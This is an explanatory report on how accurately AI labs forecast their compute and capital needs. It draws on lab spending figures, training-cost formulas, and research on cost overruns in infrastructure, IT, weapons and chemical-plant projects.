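# How Well AI Labs Can Forecast the Compute and Capital That Advanced AI Needs

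## What labs forecast and how their errors are measured

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and run their models on specialised chips, in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". Chips, buildings and power connections take time to supply, so a lab has to decide how much compute to order well before it knows what its next models will need or how many customers will pay for them. Each order therefore depends on a forecast, and the spending is now large enough that a bad forecast could ruin the company that made it.

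In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company did not buy more compute. Amodei put the delay between ordering compute and being able to use it at "a year or two." Anthropic had entered 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought compute for that outcome and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of chips that it expected to come online from 2027, which is consistent with the delay Amodei described.

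Ordering too little compute also costs money. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on compute rented at short notice. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under the company's multi-year deals. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Only the premium over multi-year prices is a penalty for under-ordering, so the penalty was less than the full $5.0 billion. The quarter also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have shown an operating profit.

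### Six quantities behind "the cost of AI"

People who talk about what AI costs may have any of these in mind:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training a model takes |
| Training-run cost | The cost of computing for a model's final training run, without failed runs, experiments, staff or serving users |
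| Compute spending | All that a lab pays for computing in a period, including experiments, training and inference (running finished models for users) |
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Outlays on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment |
| Compute commitment | A contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years |
| Cash burn | The amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received in a period, also called negative free cash flow |

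A model's final training run can cost far less than a lab spends on compute in a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the final run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million. OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and just under $2 billion to inference. The cost of the final run of its largest model was therefore equal to about 6% of a year's compute spending. The $7 billion is partly a forecast, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the last quarter. It also depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years in its accounts.

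Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Most of the rest of OpenAI's spending went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models it never released. The shares for final runs imply that a lab's research compute costs roughly four to ten times as much as its final runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. The estimates differ partly because Cottier, Rahman and colleagues counted the work behind a single model, while Denain and Wu counted all the compute a lab's researchers used.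 Still, a budget for a whole lab based on the older multiplier would probably have been far too low.

A lab's spending on R&D compute can rise while the compute used in its final training runs falls. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

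The cost of acquiring hardware also differs from the cost of using it for a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but they attributed only $40 million in hardware and energy costs to the training run. They assumed that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, leaving about 72% after twelve months, and counted only the value lost during a run as its hardware cost. For a three-month run, that is about 8% of the chips' value. Pricing the same runs at public rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average.

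OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, which keeps most of the capital expenditure (capex) off their books, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing: capex was $482 million in the first half of 2026, while compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Anthropic's capex therefore understates its spending on compute by a factor of more than ten. Other companies buy the chips that Anthropic rents. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one arrangement in which investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years.

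Cash burn is an equally poor guide to what a lab owes. Fortune cited investor forecasts that Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025. In the first half of 2026, by Tully's estimate, it had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, but it also held infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion.

### From a planned model to a budget

To turn a planned model into a bill, a lab starts from two numbers: N, the count of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and D, the count of tokens (fragments of text or other data) in the training material. A standard approximation gives the training compute:

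C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

Dividing C by the speed of a chip gives the chip-time. No chip runs at its peak speed throughout, so the calculation includes utilisation, the fraction of the peak that training achieves. Denain and Wu convert operations to dollars this way:

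cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Take an invented model with a trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens:

- **Operations:** 6 × 10¹² × 1.8 × 10¹³ is about 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Speed:** a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 30% utilisation, delivers 3 × 10¹⁴.
- **Chip-time:** the run needs 3.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 100 million chip-hours.
- **Chips:** to finish in 100 days (2,400 hours), the lab needs about 42,000 of them.
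- **Dollars:** at $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $200 million.

If the lab instead bought the cluster at an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, it would pay about $1.7 billion up front and still own the hardware afterwards.

Some of these inputs are known when the lab places its order. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, the lab chooses the length of the run, and a signed contract sets the price. Without a contract, the price can change substantially. Epoch AI noted that hourly chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Utilisation is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The example run costs $400 million at 15% utilisation and about $170 million at 35%.

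N and D are the least certain inputs, because the right values depend on experiments that the lab has yet to run. They also affect the cost most, since doubling both raises it from $200 million to $800 million. The final run is only a small part of the budget. If the $200 million run were the lab's only final run that year, and took the share of research and development compute that Denain and Wu found, the lab's total research compute would cost between about $0.9 billion and $2.1 billion. Inference is an additional cost that depends on customer demand, which is hard to predict from the model's design.

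### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A forecast is what a lab expects to spend or use, a target is what it wants, and a commitment is what it must pay under contract. OpenAI's internal expectation of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, is a forecast. When Anthropic expanded its deal with Amazon in April 2026, the aim of having a gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips running within the year was a target. Missing it might mean only that the chips arrived late, which would not show whether Anthropic had judged its needs correctly. Meeting a commitment does not show this either, because a lab can pay in full for far more than it needs.

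Commitments are also hard to count. Tully's $630 billion came from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the same document to count at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. A week later, the company's amended filing listed $895.4 billion. Rijo reported that this figure includes contracts signed after the end of September and covers about two decades. None of these figures is a forecast of spending in any one year.

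Not all of the contracted spending is binding. Tully found that 70% of the contracts by value were non-cancellable. Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but PitchBook (2026) notes that either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's firm obligation at any time is therefore about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, rather than the full value of the contract.

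Spending forecasts are also hard to score because the forecaster partly controls the outcome. A lab that expects to spend $20 billion can make its forecast exactly right by signing contracts for that amount. Whether it needed that much has to be judged from other evidence, such as idle capacity or, in Anthropic's case, expensive rentals at short notice.

### The error ratio

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is the error ratio, the actual figure divided by the forecast. If a lab expected to spend $10 billion and spent $15 billion, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

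Ratios of outcome to forecast suit this field better than differences in dollars because the quantities grow several-fold a year. A $5 billion miss is serious on a forecast of $10 billion but minor on one of $100 billion, so an average of dollar errors would reflect almost only the most recent years. Percentage errors are uneven because an outcome at twice the forecast counts as +100% and an outcome at half the forecast counts as −50%, although both forecasts were wrong by the same factor. Taking logarithms of the ratios makes these errors equal in size, since ln 2 is 0.69 and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The mean of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to forecast too low, while the mean of their logarithms is zero.

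The logarithm also converts an error in size into an error in timing. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, an error ratio of R corresponds to ln R ÷ ln g years. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a forecast that is half the actual figure is about seven and a half months behind. For a quantity that grows 5% a year, the same ratio would put the forecast 14 years behind.

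Errors in a growth rate compound, so a ratio of actual to forecast revenue means little unless we know how far ahead the forecast looked. In Amodei's example, revenue starts at $10 billion and grows fivefold a year instead of the forecast tenfold, which gives a ratio of 0.5 after one year and 0.25 after two.

The measure fails for cash burn, which can pass through zero and change sign, as Anthropic's did between 2025 and 2026. The difference between the forecast and actual figures, perhaps as a share of revenue, is more informative in that case. The measure is also misleading when the two figures cover different things. For example, dividing OpenAI's $7 billion of compute spending in 2024 by the $400 million for GPT-4.5's final run gives 17.5, but this is not a forecasting error because the second figure covers only one training run.

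A cost overrun is a narrower measure that applies to projects of fixed scope, such as a tunnel of a set length. It is the actual cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. A lab's annual compute spending has no fixed scope. Suppose a lab budgets $10 billion, finds twice the expected demand, and rents twice as many chips as planned at a price 10% lower than planned. It spends $18 billion, for an error ratio of 1.8, even though each unit of compute came in under budget. Splitting the ratio into quantity (2.0) and price (0.9) shows that the lab underestimated how much compute it would want and overestimated the price. A single data centre of a stated capacity does have a fixed scope, so "overrun" is an appropriate term for it.

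If labs resemble the builders of railways and dams, they will tend to underestimate the compute and capital they need. Past overruns on such projects give a rough idea of how much, though few authors have applied that record directly to AI labs. If compute and its cost grow as regularly as Cottier and colleagues assumed when they projected a billion-dollar training run by 2027, extending the measured trend should give ratios close to 1. If demand is the main uncertainty, as Amodei holds, the ratios will fall on both sides of 1, depending on how fast customers' spending grows.

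## The case for expecting underestimates: cost overruns in large projects

The case that labs will underestimate the compute and capital they need begins with large projects outside AI. Since the 1990s Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford and later the IT University of Copenhagen, has compared the actual costs of railways, dams, power plants and computer systems with their planners' estimates. His database is probably the largest of its kind, and much of the debate about cost overruns is about how to interpret it.

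### The overrun record

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, worth $90 billion in total, with their budgets at the time of the decision to build, both in constant prices. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% higher on average. The average overrun was largest for rail, at 45%, and smallest for roads, at 20%. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

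The database later grew to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that 91.5% of them ran over budget, over schedule or both, and that 0.5% met all their targets for cost, time and benefits. The book also gives a mean cost overrun of 62% for major building projects. Levinson (2023), in *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review*, makes that scope clear, but the strategy+business review, *Why do large projects go over budget?*, presents the figure as an average for big projects in general. In IT, 18% of projects had cost overruns above 50%, and the average overrun among those projects was 447%.

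The 91.5% is a poor guide to cost, because it includes projects that were merely late. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, had comparable cost figures for 11,011 projects, and 5,596 of those, or 51%, went over budget. The averages are bad because overruns tend to be much larger than savings. They also vary enormously by type:

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share more than 50% over |
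|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

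These figures exclude inflation and compare final costs with the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money. Comparing them with earlier estimates would give larger overruns. The researchers accepted only written records, and they suspect that organisations with good records also manage projects better than average, so projects as a whole may have done worse.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT projects with 22 other project types and found that IT had the highest risk of extreme overruns. Yet only about 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants, according to Percival's summary of the paper in a newsletter on government reform. Percival puts the average overrun among the worst 18% of IT projects at 453%. Those projects alone would add about 83 percentage points to the mean overrun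 for IT, which is only 73%, so the other 82% must have come in about 12% under budget on average.

Overruns in an earlier sample were distributed in the same way. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The data came from 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached, and from US agencies through freedom-of-information requests. Cancelled projects are missing, which probably makes the overruns look smaller than they were. Most of the projects were also tiny by the standards of AI, with a median budget of $0.7 million. The worst ratio, about 280, was for workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

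First cost estimates for railways, dams and nuclear plants are usually too low. Estimates for IT projects are usually about right or a little high, but occasionally they are so low that the overrun is ruinous.

### The planning fallacy

Researchers disagree about why estimates come out low, and their explanations imply different things for an AI lab raising money. None of them studied AI labs, so the predictions about labs here are inferences from each explanation.

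In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described a "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when they know that their earlier plans failed. Planners using the internal approach, now better known as the inside view, work through the steps of the project at hand. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but ten independent risks of 5% each create a 40% chance that something goes wrong, and people don't intuitively combine risks this way. Adding a safety margin helps less than it should, because planners stay close to their original estimate. Planners using the external approach, or outside view, instead base their estimate on how similar projects turned out.

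*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times as long, and four students had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their own best guess. When asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave answers averaging 48.6 days, still less than the actual average. Students who predicted a later date generally did finish later, so the guesses contained some information.

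To test whether the students were optimistic because they wanted to look good, Buehler and colleagues told some participants in a second study that its purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. These participants were just as optimistic as the others. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, and 7% concerned past experience. The bias disappeared in a fourth study, when the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated the time needed.

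A lab that estimates a training run's cost from its parameters, tokens and utilisation is taking an inside view, because it prices only the run that works. Such a budget could leave out most of the research compute, since final runs use only a small part of it. If the planning fallacy is the main cause of error, a lab's private forecasts should be as low as the ones it shows investors, and informed outsiders should forecast more accurately than the lab. But unlike the students, who could take more time, a lab with a fixed number of chips cannot easily use more compute than it has. Its models might then be late while its spending stays close to forecast, and the error ratio for compute spending would not reflect its optimism.

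Kahneman and Tversky also thought that the more unusual a project seems, the less its planners consult the record of other projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, use that term for the tendency to see one's own decisions as singular, and suspect that it leads to poor performance. People who believe they are building the first machine as capable as a human have an obvious reason to see their project as unique. Flyvbjerg (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, recalls making the mistake himself. He assumed that data from other projects could not help Sweden estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear plants, until a Swedish official proposed using his figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and rail as a lower bound.

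### Strategic misrepresentation

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that cost underestimates were best explained by "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", though they conceded that their statistics could not prove intent. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn, but the errors they found were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in 70 years. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the people who produce it rarely suffer when it proves wrong. Their evidence on intent came from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, whose interviewees admitted that they had "cooked" transit forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

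Among large projects, the closest precedent for a lab that raises private money is the Channel Tunnel. When Eurotunnel sold shares to the public in 1987, its prospectus called the techniques well proven and suggested 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Investors had been shown a best case, which they could easily have mistaken for the expected cost.

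An AI lab also needs to please investors, but understating the cost of compute may not help. A low cost estimate helps a railway promoter win approval for a particular line, whereas a lab is selling growth, and a huge compute target can attract capital and persuade suppliers to reserve chips. A lab would more plausibly misrepresent the figures that investors worry about, by forecasting too little cash burn, too much revenue and too early a first profitable year. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) documents a parallel in infrastructure, where projects have benefit shortfalls as well as cost overruns. A lab could also present each funding round as sufficient and then return for more, much as promoters of public works reveal costs a little at a time.

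If labs deliberately understate costs, their internal forecasts should be higher than the ones they give investors, a gap the planning fallacy would not produce. Labs may also have less incentive to deceive than the promoters of a one-off tunnel did, because a lab that raises money from the same investors every year or two has a reputation to protect.

### The winner's curse

Estimates can be too low even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013), a direct reply to Flyvbjerg's deception thesis, shows that a bias is bound to arise whenever predictions influence which projects go ahead. Builders are more likely to choose a project whose cost they have underestimated, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Researchers who study only completed projects never see the ones that were dropped because their costs were overestimated.

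Suppose a government is choosing among three equally useful bridges that would each really cost $100 million. Its engineers make unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government builds the bridge with the lowest estimate. That estimate will average about $83 million, so the bridge will typically cost a fifth more than planned. It will go over budget unless all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in eight. The resulting 87.5% rate of overruns is close to the 86% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for transport projects.

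That match undermines the argument that one-sided errors indicate lying, though it does not show that selection caused the transport overruns, because real alternatives are rarely so alike. Selection would also keep producing overruns until someone corrected for it, so the lack of improvement over 70 years is not decisive evidence of lying. In the working-paper version, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), Eliasson and Fosgerau used a database of projects to argue that the effect can be substantial, but that cost-benefit ratios are still useful for choosing projects.

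For AI labs, the curse should grow with the number of alternatives considered for the same funding. Investors have only a few frontier labs to choose from, but each lab can choose among many data-centre sites, suppliers and ideas for the next model. The options that look cheapest will tend to cost more than estimated, even if the lab's estimates are unbiased across all the options it considered. A forecast of the lab's total spending involves less selection than a forecast for the site it picked, so it should be less biased.

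### Fat tails

The fourth explanation concerns the size of the worst overruns. If cost ratios followed a bell curve, a tenfold overrun would practically never happen. Flyvbjerg and colleagues instead fit the upper end with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the ratio X of actual to estimated cost exceeds some value x is:

P(X > x) = (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x₀ is the point where the tail begins, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put α at 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission and pipelines together. For IT, α is 0.92 according to Percival's summary, and no other project type has an α of 1 or less. These values imply that, among projects whose costs have already reached twice their budget, about one in 70 in the first group will reach ten times its budget, compared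 with more than one in five in IT.

The IT value depends on how one fits the tail. In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted only ratios above 2 and got the equivalent of 1.3, at which the mean is finite. (They printed 2.3 because they reported the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.) Either value is a reason to distrust averages. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported a mean overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects, while the 2022 sample had a mean of 80%. The samples may differ in other ways, but fat tails do make averages jump when a sample gains a few extreme cases.

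The 2022 study proposes interdependence between components as a cause. A fault in one component of an IT system forces changes in the components that rely on it, and those changes cause further faults. In a computer simulation, such chain reactions were enough to turn one problem into a substantial overrun.

A lab with this kind of risk could forecast well for years and then have a project cost several times its forecast. If each forecast had an 18% chance of a large overrun, as in IT, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in five independent forecasts. A short run of accurate budgets would therefore be weak evidence of skill. At the scale of a frontier lab, available funding also limits how large a recorded overrun can be. A $10 billion project cannot cost $100 billion if nobody will lend the difference, so the lab would probably cancel it or build a smaller cluster. If the lab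 cancelled it, a record that left out cancelled projects, like the IT data, would not show the failure.

### Disputes over baselines, scope and the "hiding hand"

Critics including the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. One dispute is over which estimate to use as the baseline. Estimates improve as engineers complete the design and contractors submit bids, so an overrun looks much larger when measured against an early estimate than against a late one. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate, but only three times the estimate from the year before construction began.

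Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that overruns should be measured from the estimate decision-makers had when they approved the project. Later estimates may be more accurate, but they came too late to inform the decision. That seems right for judging decisions, and it gives everyone a common standard. An overrun percentage is nearly useless unless its baseline is stated. If a lab announces a data centre, signs the lease a year later and then revises the design, the size of the overrun depends on which of those three points it is measured from.

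The other dispute is about whether added scope counts as an overrun. Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line light railway after approving it, so the first estimate and the final cost cover different work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters routinely get projects approved by leaving out safety and environmental costs that they will have to pay later. On that view, the Blue Line's extra costs belong in the overrun.

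This reply is persuasive for costs that the planner could have foreseen. It is weaker when the owner later decides to buy something bigger, as AI labs do when demand exceeds what they planned for. The record of overruns is little help in predicting how badly a lab will misjudge demand.

The development economist Albert Hirschman thought underestimates could do good. He argued that a "hiding hand" conceals a project's difficulties from planners, who would otherwise never start. It also conceals their ability to solve problems, which they discover once they are committed. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us," he wrote, as quoted by Flyvbjerg and Gardner. If this were the general rule, projects that cost more than expected should also deliver more than expected. But in Flyvbjerg's data, costs run over while benefits fall short. A frontier lab might still be an exception, since its revenue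 can multiply in a year, unlike a tunnel's traffic. For investors, the hiding hand would excuse an underestimate of costs only if revenue was underestimated too.

### A solar farm or an IT system?

Solar farms had an average cost overrun of 1% and IT projects 73%, so the overrun to expect for an AI cluster depends heavily on which of them it resembles. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another and only weakly on parts of other units. Solar cells make up panels, panels make up arrays, and arrays make up farms, so the builders repeat one simple task and get better at it. Problems in one module mostly don't spread to others. The builders of a nuclear plant, by contrast, have to make thousands of custom parts work together, often for the first time, and the plant earns nothing until they finish.

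The 2026 paper classes solar, wind, transmission and pipelines as "modular natives", meaning they are modular from conception. Their mean overrun was 12%, against 54% for everything else. But nobody has a good measure of modularity, so the researchers ranked the 23 project types by overrun and then argued that the four with the lowest overruns were the modular ones. Roads rank next and count as non-modular, though their figures are almost the same as those for pipelines. IT also makes up more than half of the non-modular group. Without it, that group's mean overrun falls to about 33%, which is still well above 12%.

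Physically, an AI cluster looks like a good candidate for the modular group. It consists of thousands of identical chips in identical racks, and a company can build the same hall at many sites. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also class data centres and batteries as modular natives, but they have no cost data on them yet.

By their own definition of a module, however, a cluster is closer to a solar farm when it runs finished models than when it trains a new one. When a solar panel breaks, the farm loses only that panel's output. Training spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or network link can hold up all the other chips. When a cluster serves users, each group of servers can answer its own requests, and a half-finished data centre can start earning money.

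Speed also affects cost overruns, and for labs it can reduce or increase them. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, treats fast building as a natural complement to modularity. One reason speed helps is that shorter projects are less exposed to shocks. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk of public-sector IT projects. A lab that fills a hall with chips in a year is less likely to face a recession or supply crisis partway through than the builders of a dam are. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues also blame IT's extreme overruns on hasty decisions, and labs that are racing one another have strong reasons to decide quickly.

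Past overruns therefore suggest different expectations for different parts of a lab's budget. Chips, racks and halls of a design the builder has used before most resemble project types with mean overruns of roughly 10% to 20%. A new chip generation or a purpose-built power plant should raise that figure because it makes the site more bespoke. The research compute needed to make a new model work is more like an IT project. The typical IT project stays within budget, but roughly one in five exceeds its budget by more than half.

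## Cost forecasts in research and weapons programmes

Most projects in Flyvbjerg's database use technology that already works somewhere, whereas a frontier lab budgets partly for methods its researchers haven't found yet. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, has better evidence on budgeting for undeveloped technology. In the 1950s it began comparing weapons' estimated and actual costs. Its researchers found that first estimates for new technology were often less than half the eventual cost, and that most of the error went away once engineers knew what they were building.

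### Weapons of the 1950s

Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962, first circulated by RAND in 1959) compared successive estimates of production cost for 22 American fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and missiles. For each weapon, they divided the latest estimate of average unit cost by the earliest. The mean ratio was 6.5, though one missile had a ratio of 57.6. Part of the increase came from inflation and from the military usually buying fewer weapons than planned, which raises the average because the first units produced cost the most. Two analysts separately corrected for both effects and got mean ratios of 3.2 and 2.4.

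The errors grew with technical ambition. Experts sorted the weapons by the size of the advance each required, and the corrected ratios averaged 1.3 to 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 to 1.8 for medium ones and 3.4 to 5.0 for large ones. Cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly reused existing engines and airframes, averaged 1.2. The experts may have been quicker to call a programme ambitious if they knew it had gone badly, so the true relationship could be somewhat weaker.

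Marshall and Meckling also concluded that estimates improve as development proceeds, but they did not tabulate errors by stage. Their best evidence is in a footnote about three of the ten most ambitious weapons, for which the earliest surviving estimates dated from fairly late in the programme. Those three had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and excluding them raises the mean ratio for large advances to between 4.4 and 6.7. Three cases are few, but they suggest that the costs of even very novel weapons become predictable once most of the development is over.

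Marshall and Meckling judged that engineers were fairly good at pricing a given design, and that most of the error arose because the design changed. For example, a guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds would weigh a ton, or a development plan with fifteen test models would need forty-five. Their data did not let them separate pricing errors from the effects of design changes. They argued that an estimate should be treated as a forecast of what it would cost to reach a certain performance by a certain date, because the Air Force used it that way.

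Cost, time and performance can be traded against one another. The military punished contractors more for missing a performance requirement than for missing a budget, so weapons performed fairly close to requirements while costs and schedules overran. The ten weapons with usable dates took about 1.5 times as long as planned and entered service two years late on average. But at an AI lab with a fixed supply of chips, spending would stay steady and the models would be late or less capable than planned.

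Marshall and Meckling warned that their findings might not apply to private projects. Defence contractors worked on "cost-plus" terms, under which the government reimbursed their costs and added a fee, so they lost little by bidding too low.

### Pioneer process plants

RAND's later work on chemical plants partly settles that doubt, because the companies it studied were mostly spending their own money. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) uses confidential records from 34 companies on 44 plants built in North America over the previous fifteen years. Most of the plants were the first of their kind. The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of the plants, made at five stages from early research to completed engineering.

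| Stage of estimate | Estimates | Accuracy the industry expected | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Implied error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (during research and development) | 7 | ±40% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 18 | ±30% | 62% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30 | ±20% | 78% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 27 | ±10% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 24 | ±5% | 93% | 1.1 |

The last column is the inverse of the average share. It somewhat understates the average error ratio because a few estimates were far too low, the worst being less than a fifth of the actual cost.

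Estimators liked to blame inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. Merrow and colleagues found that these accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, and the table leaves them out. To explain the rest, they fitted a regression that predicts the ratio of estimated to actual cost:

estimate ÷ actual = 1.122 − 0.0030 × novelty − 0.021 × impurities − 0.011 × steps + 0.0011 × inclusiveness − k × definition

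- **Novelty** is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology with no previous commercial use.
- **Impurities** is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble engineers had with contaminants building up in the process.
- **Steps** is the number of linked process steps in the plant.
- **Inclusiveness** is the percentage of three easily forgotten items (land, initial stocks and staff hired before opening) that the estimate covers.
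- **Definition** runs from 2, when engineering is complete and the site well understood, to 8, when nobody has chosen a site or begun engineering. Its coefficient k is 0.040 once the process has worked at or near commercial scale and 0.064 while it is still in research and development.

Suppose a plant has six steps, an impurity rating of 2, inclusiveness of 36% and half of its cost in new technology. If the company estimates the cost during research, with a definition score of 7, the equation predicts that the estimate will be 46% of the actual cost, so the plant will cost about 2.2 times as much as expected. If the company waits until the process works and engineering is complete, the prediction rises to 82%, and the plant will cost about 1.2 times as much as expected. A plant with no new technology would have reached 97% by then. Most of the error in this example therefore comes from estimating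 too early, and the new technology adds a smaller error that remains even after engineering is complete.

The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio and came within ten percentage points of the actual ratio for 83% of the estimates, but Merrow and colleagues had used those same estimates to fit it. Several of the 106 estimates often came from the same plant, so they contain less independent information than 106 estimates from different plants would. Companies also supplied the ratings after they knew how their plants had turned out. Merrow and colleagues advised firms to fit a similar equation to their own past projects before relying on the coefficients.

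The finding about early estimates probably generalises better than the numbers do. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), an earlier RAND survey, named the same influences across every type of system it covered: how well engineers had defined the system, how much it changed and how innovative it was. When a lab signs a lease for a data centre of a familiar design, the data centre is well defined, but the lab's next model may be little more than a set of hypotheses. A budget for developing that model would therefore fall close to the top row of the table. That row would suggest an error ratio of about 2, provided that the lab insisted on reaching a fixed level of capability and paid whatever it took. None of the plants in the sample did anything like training a neural network, so this is only a rough analogy.

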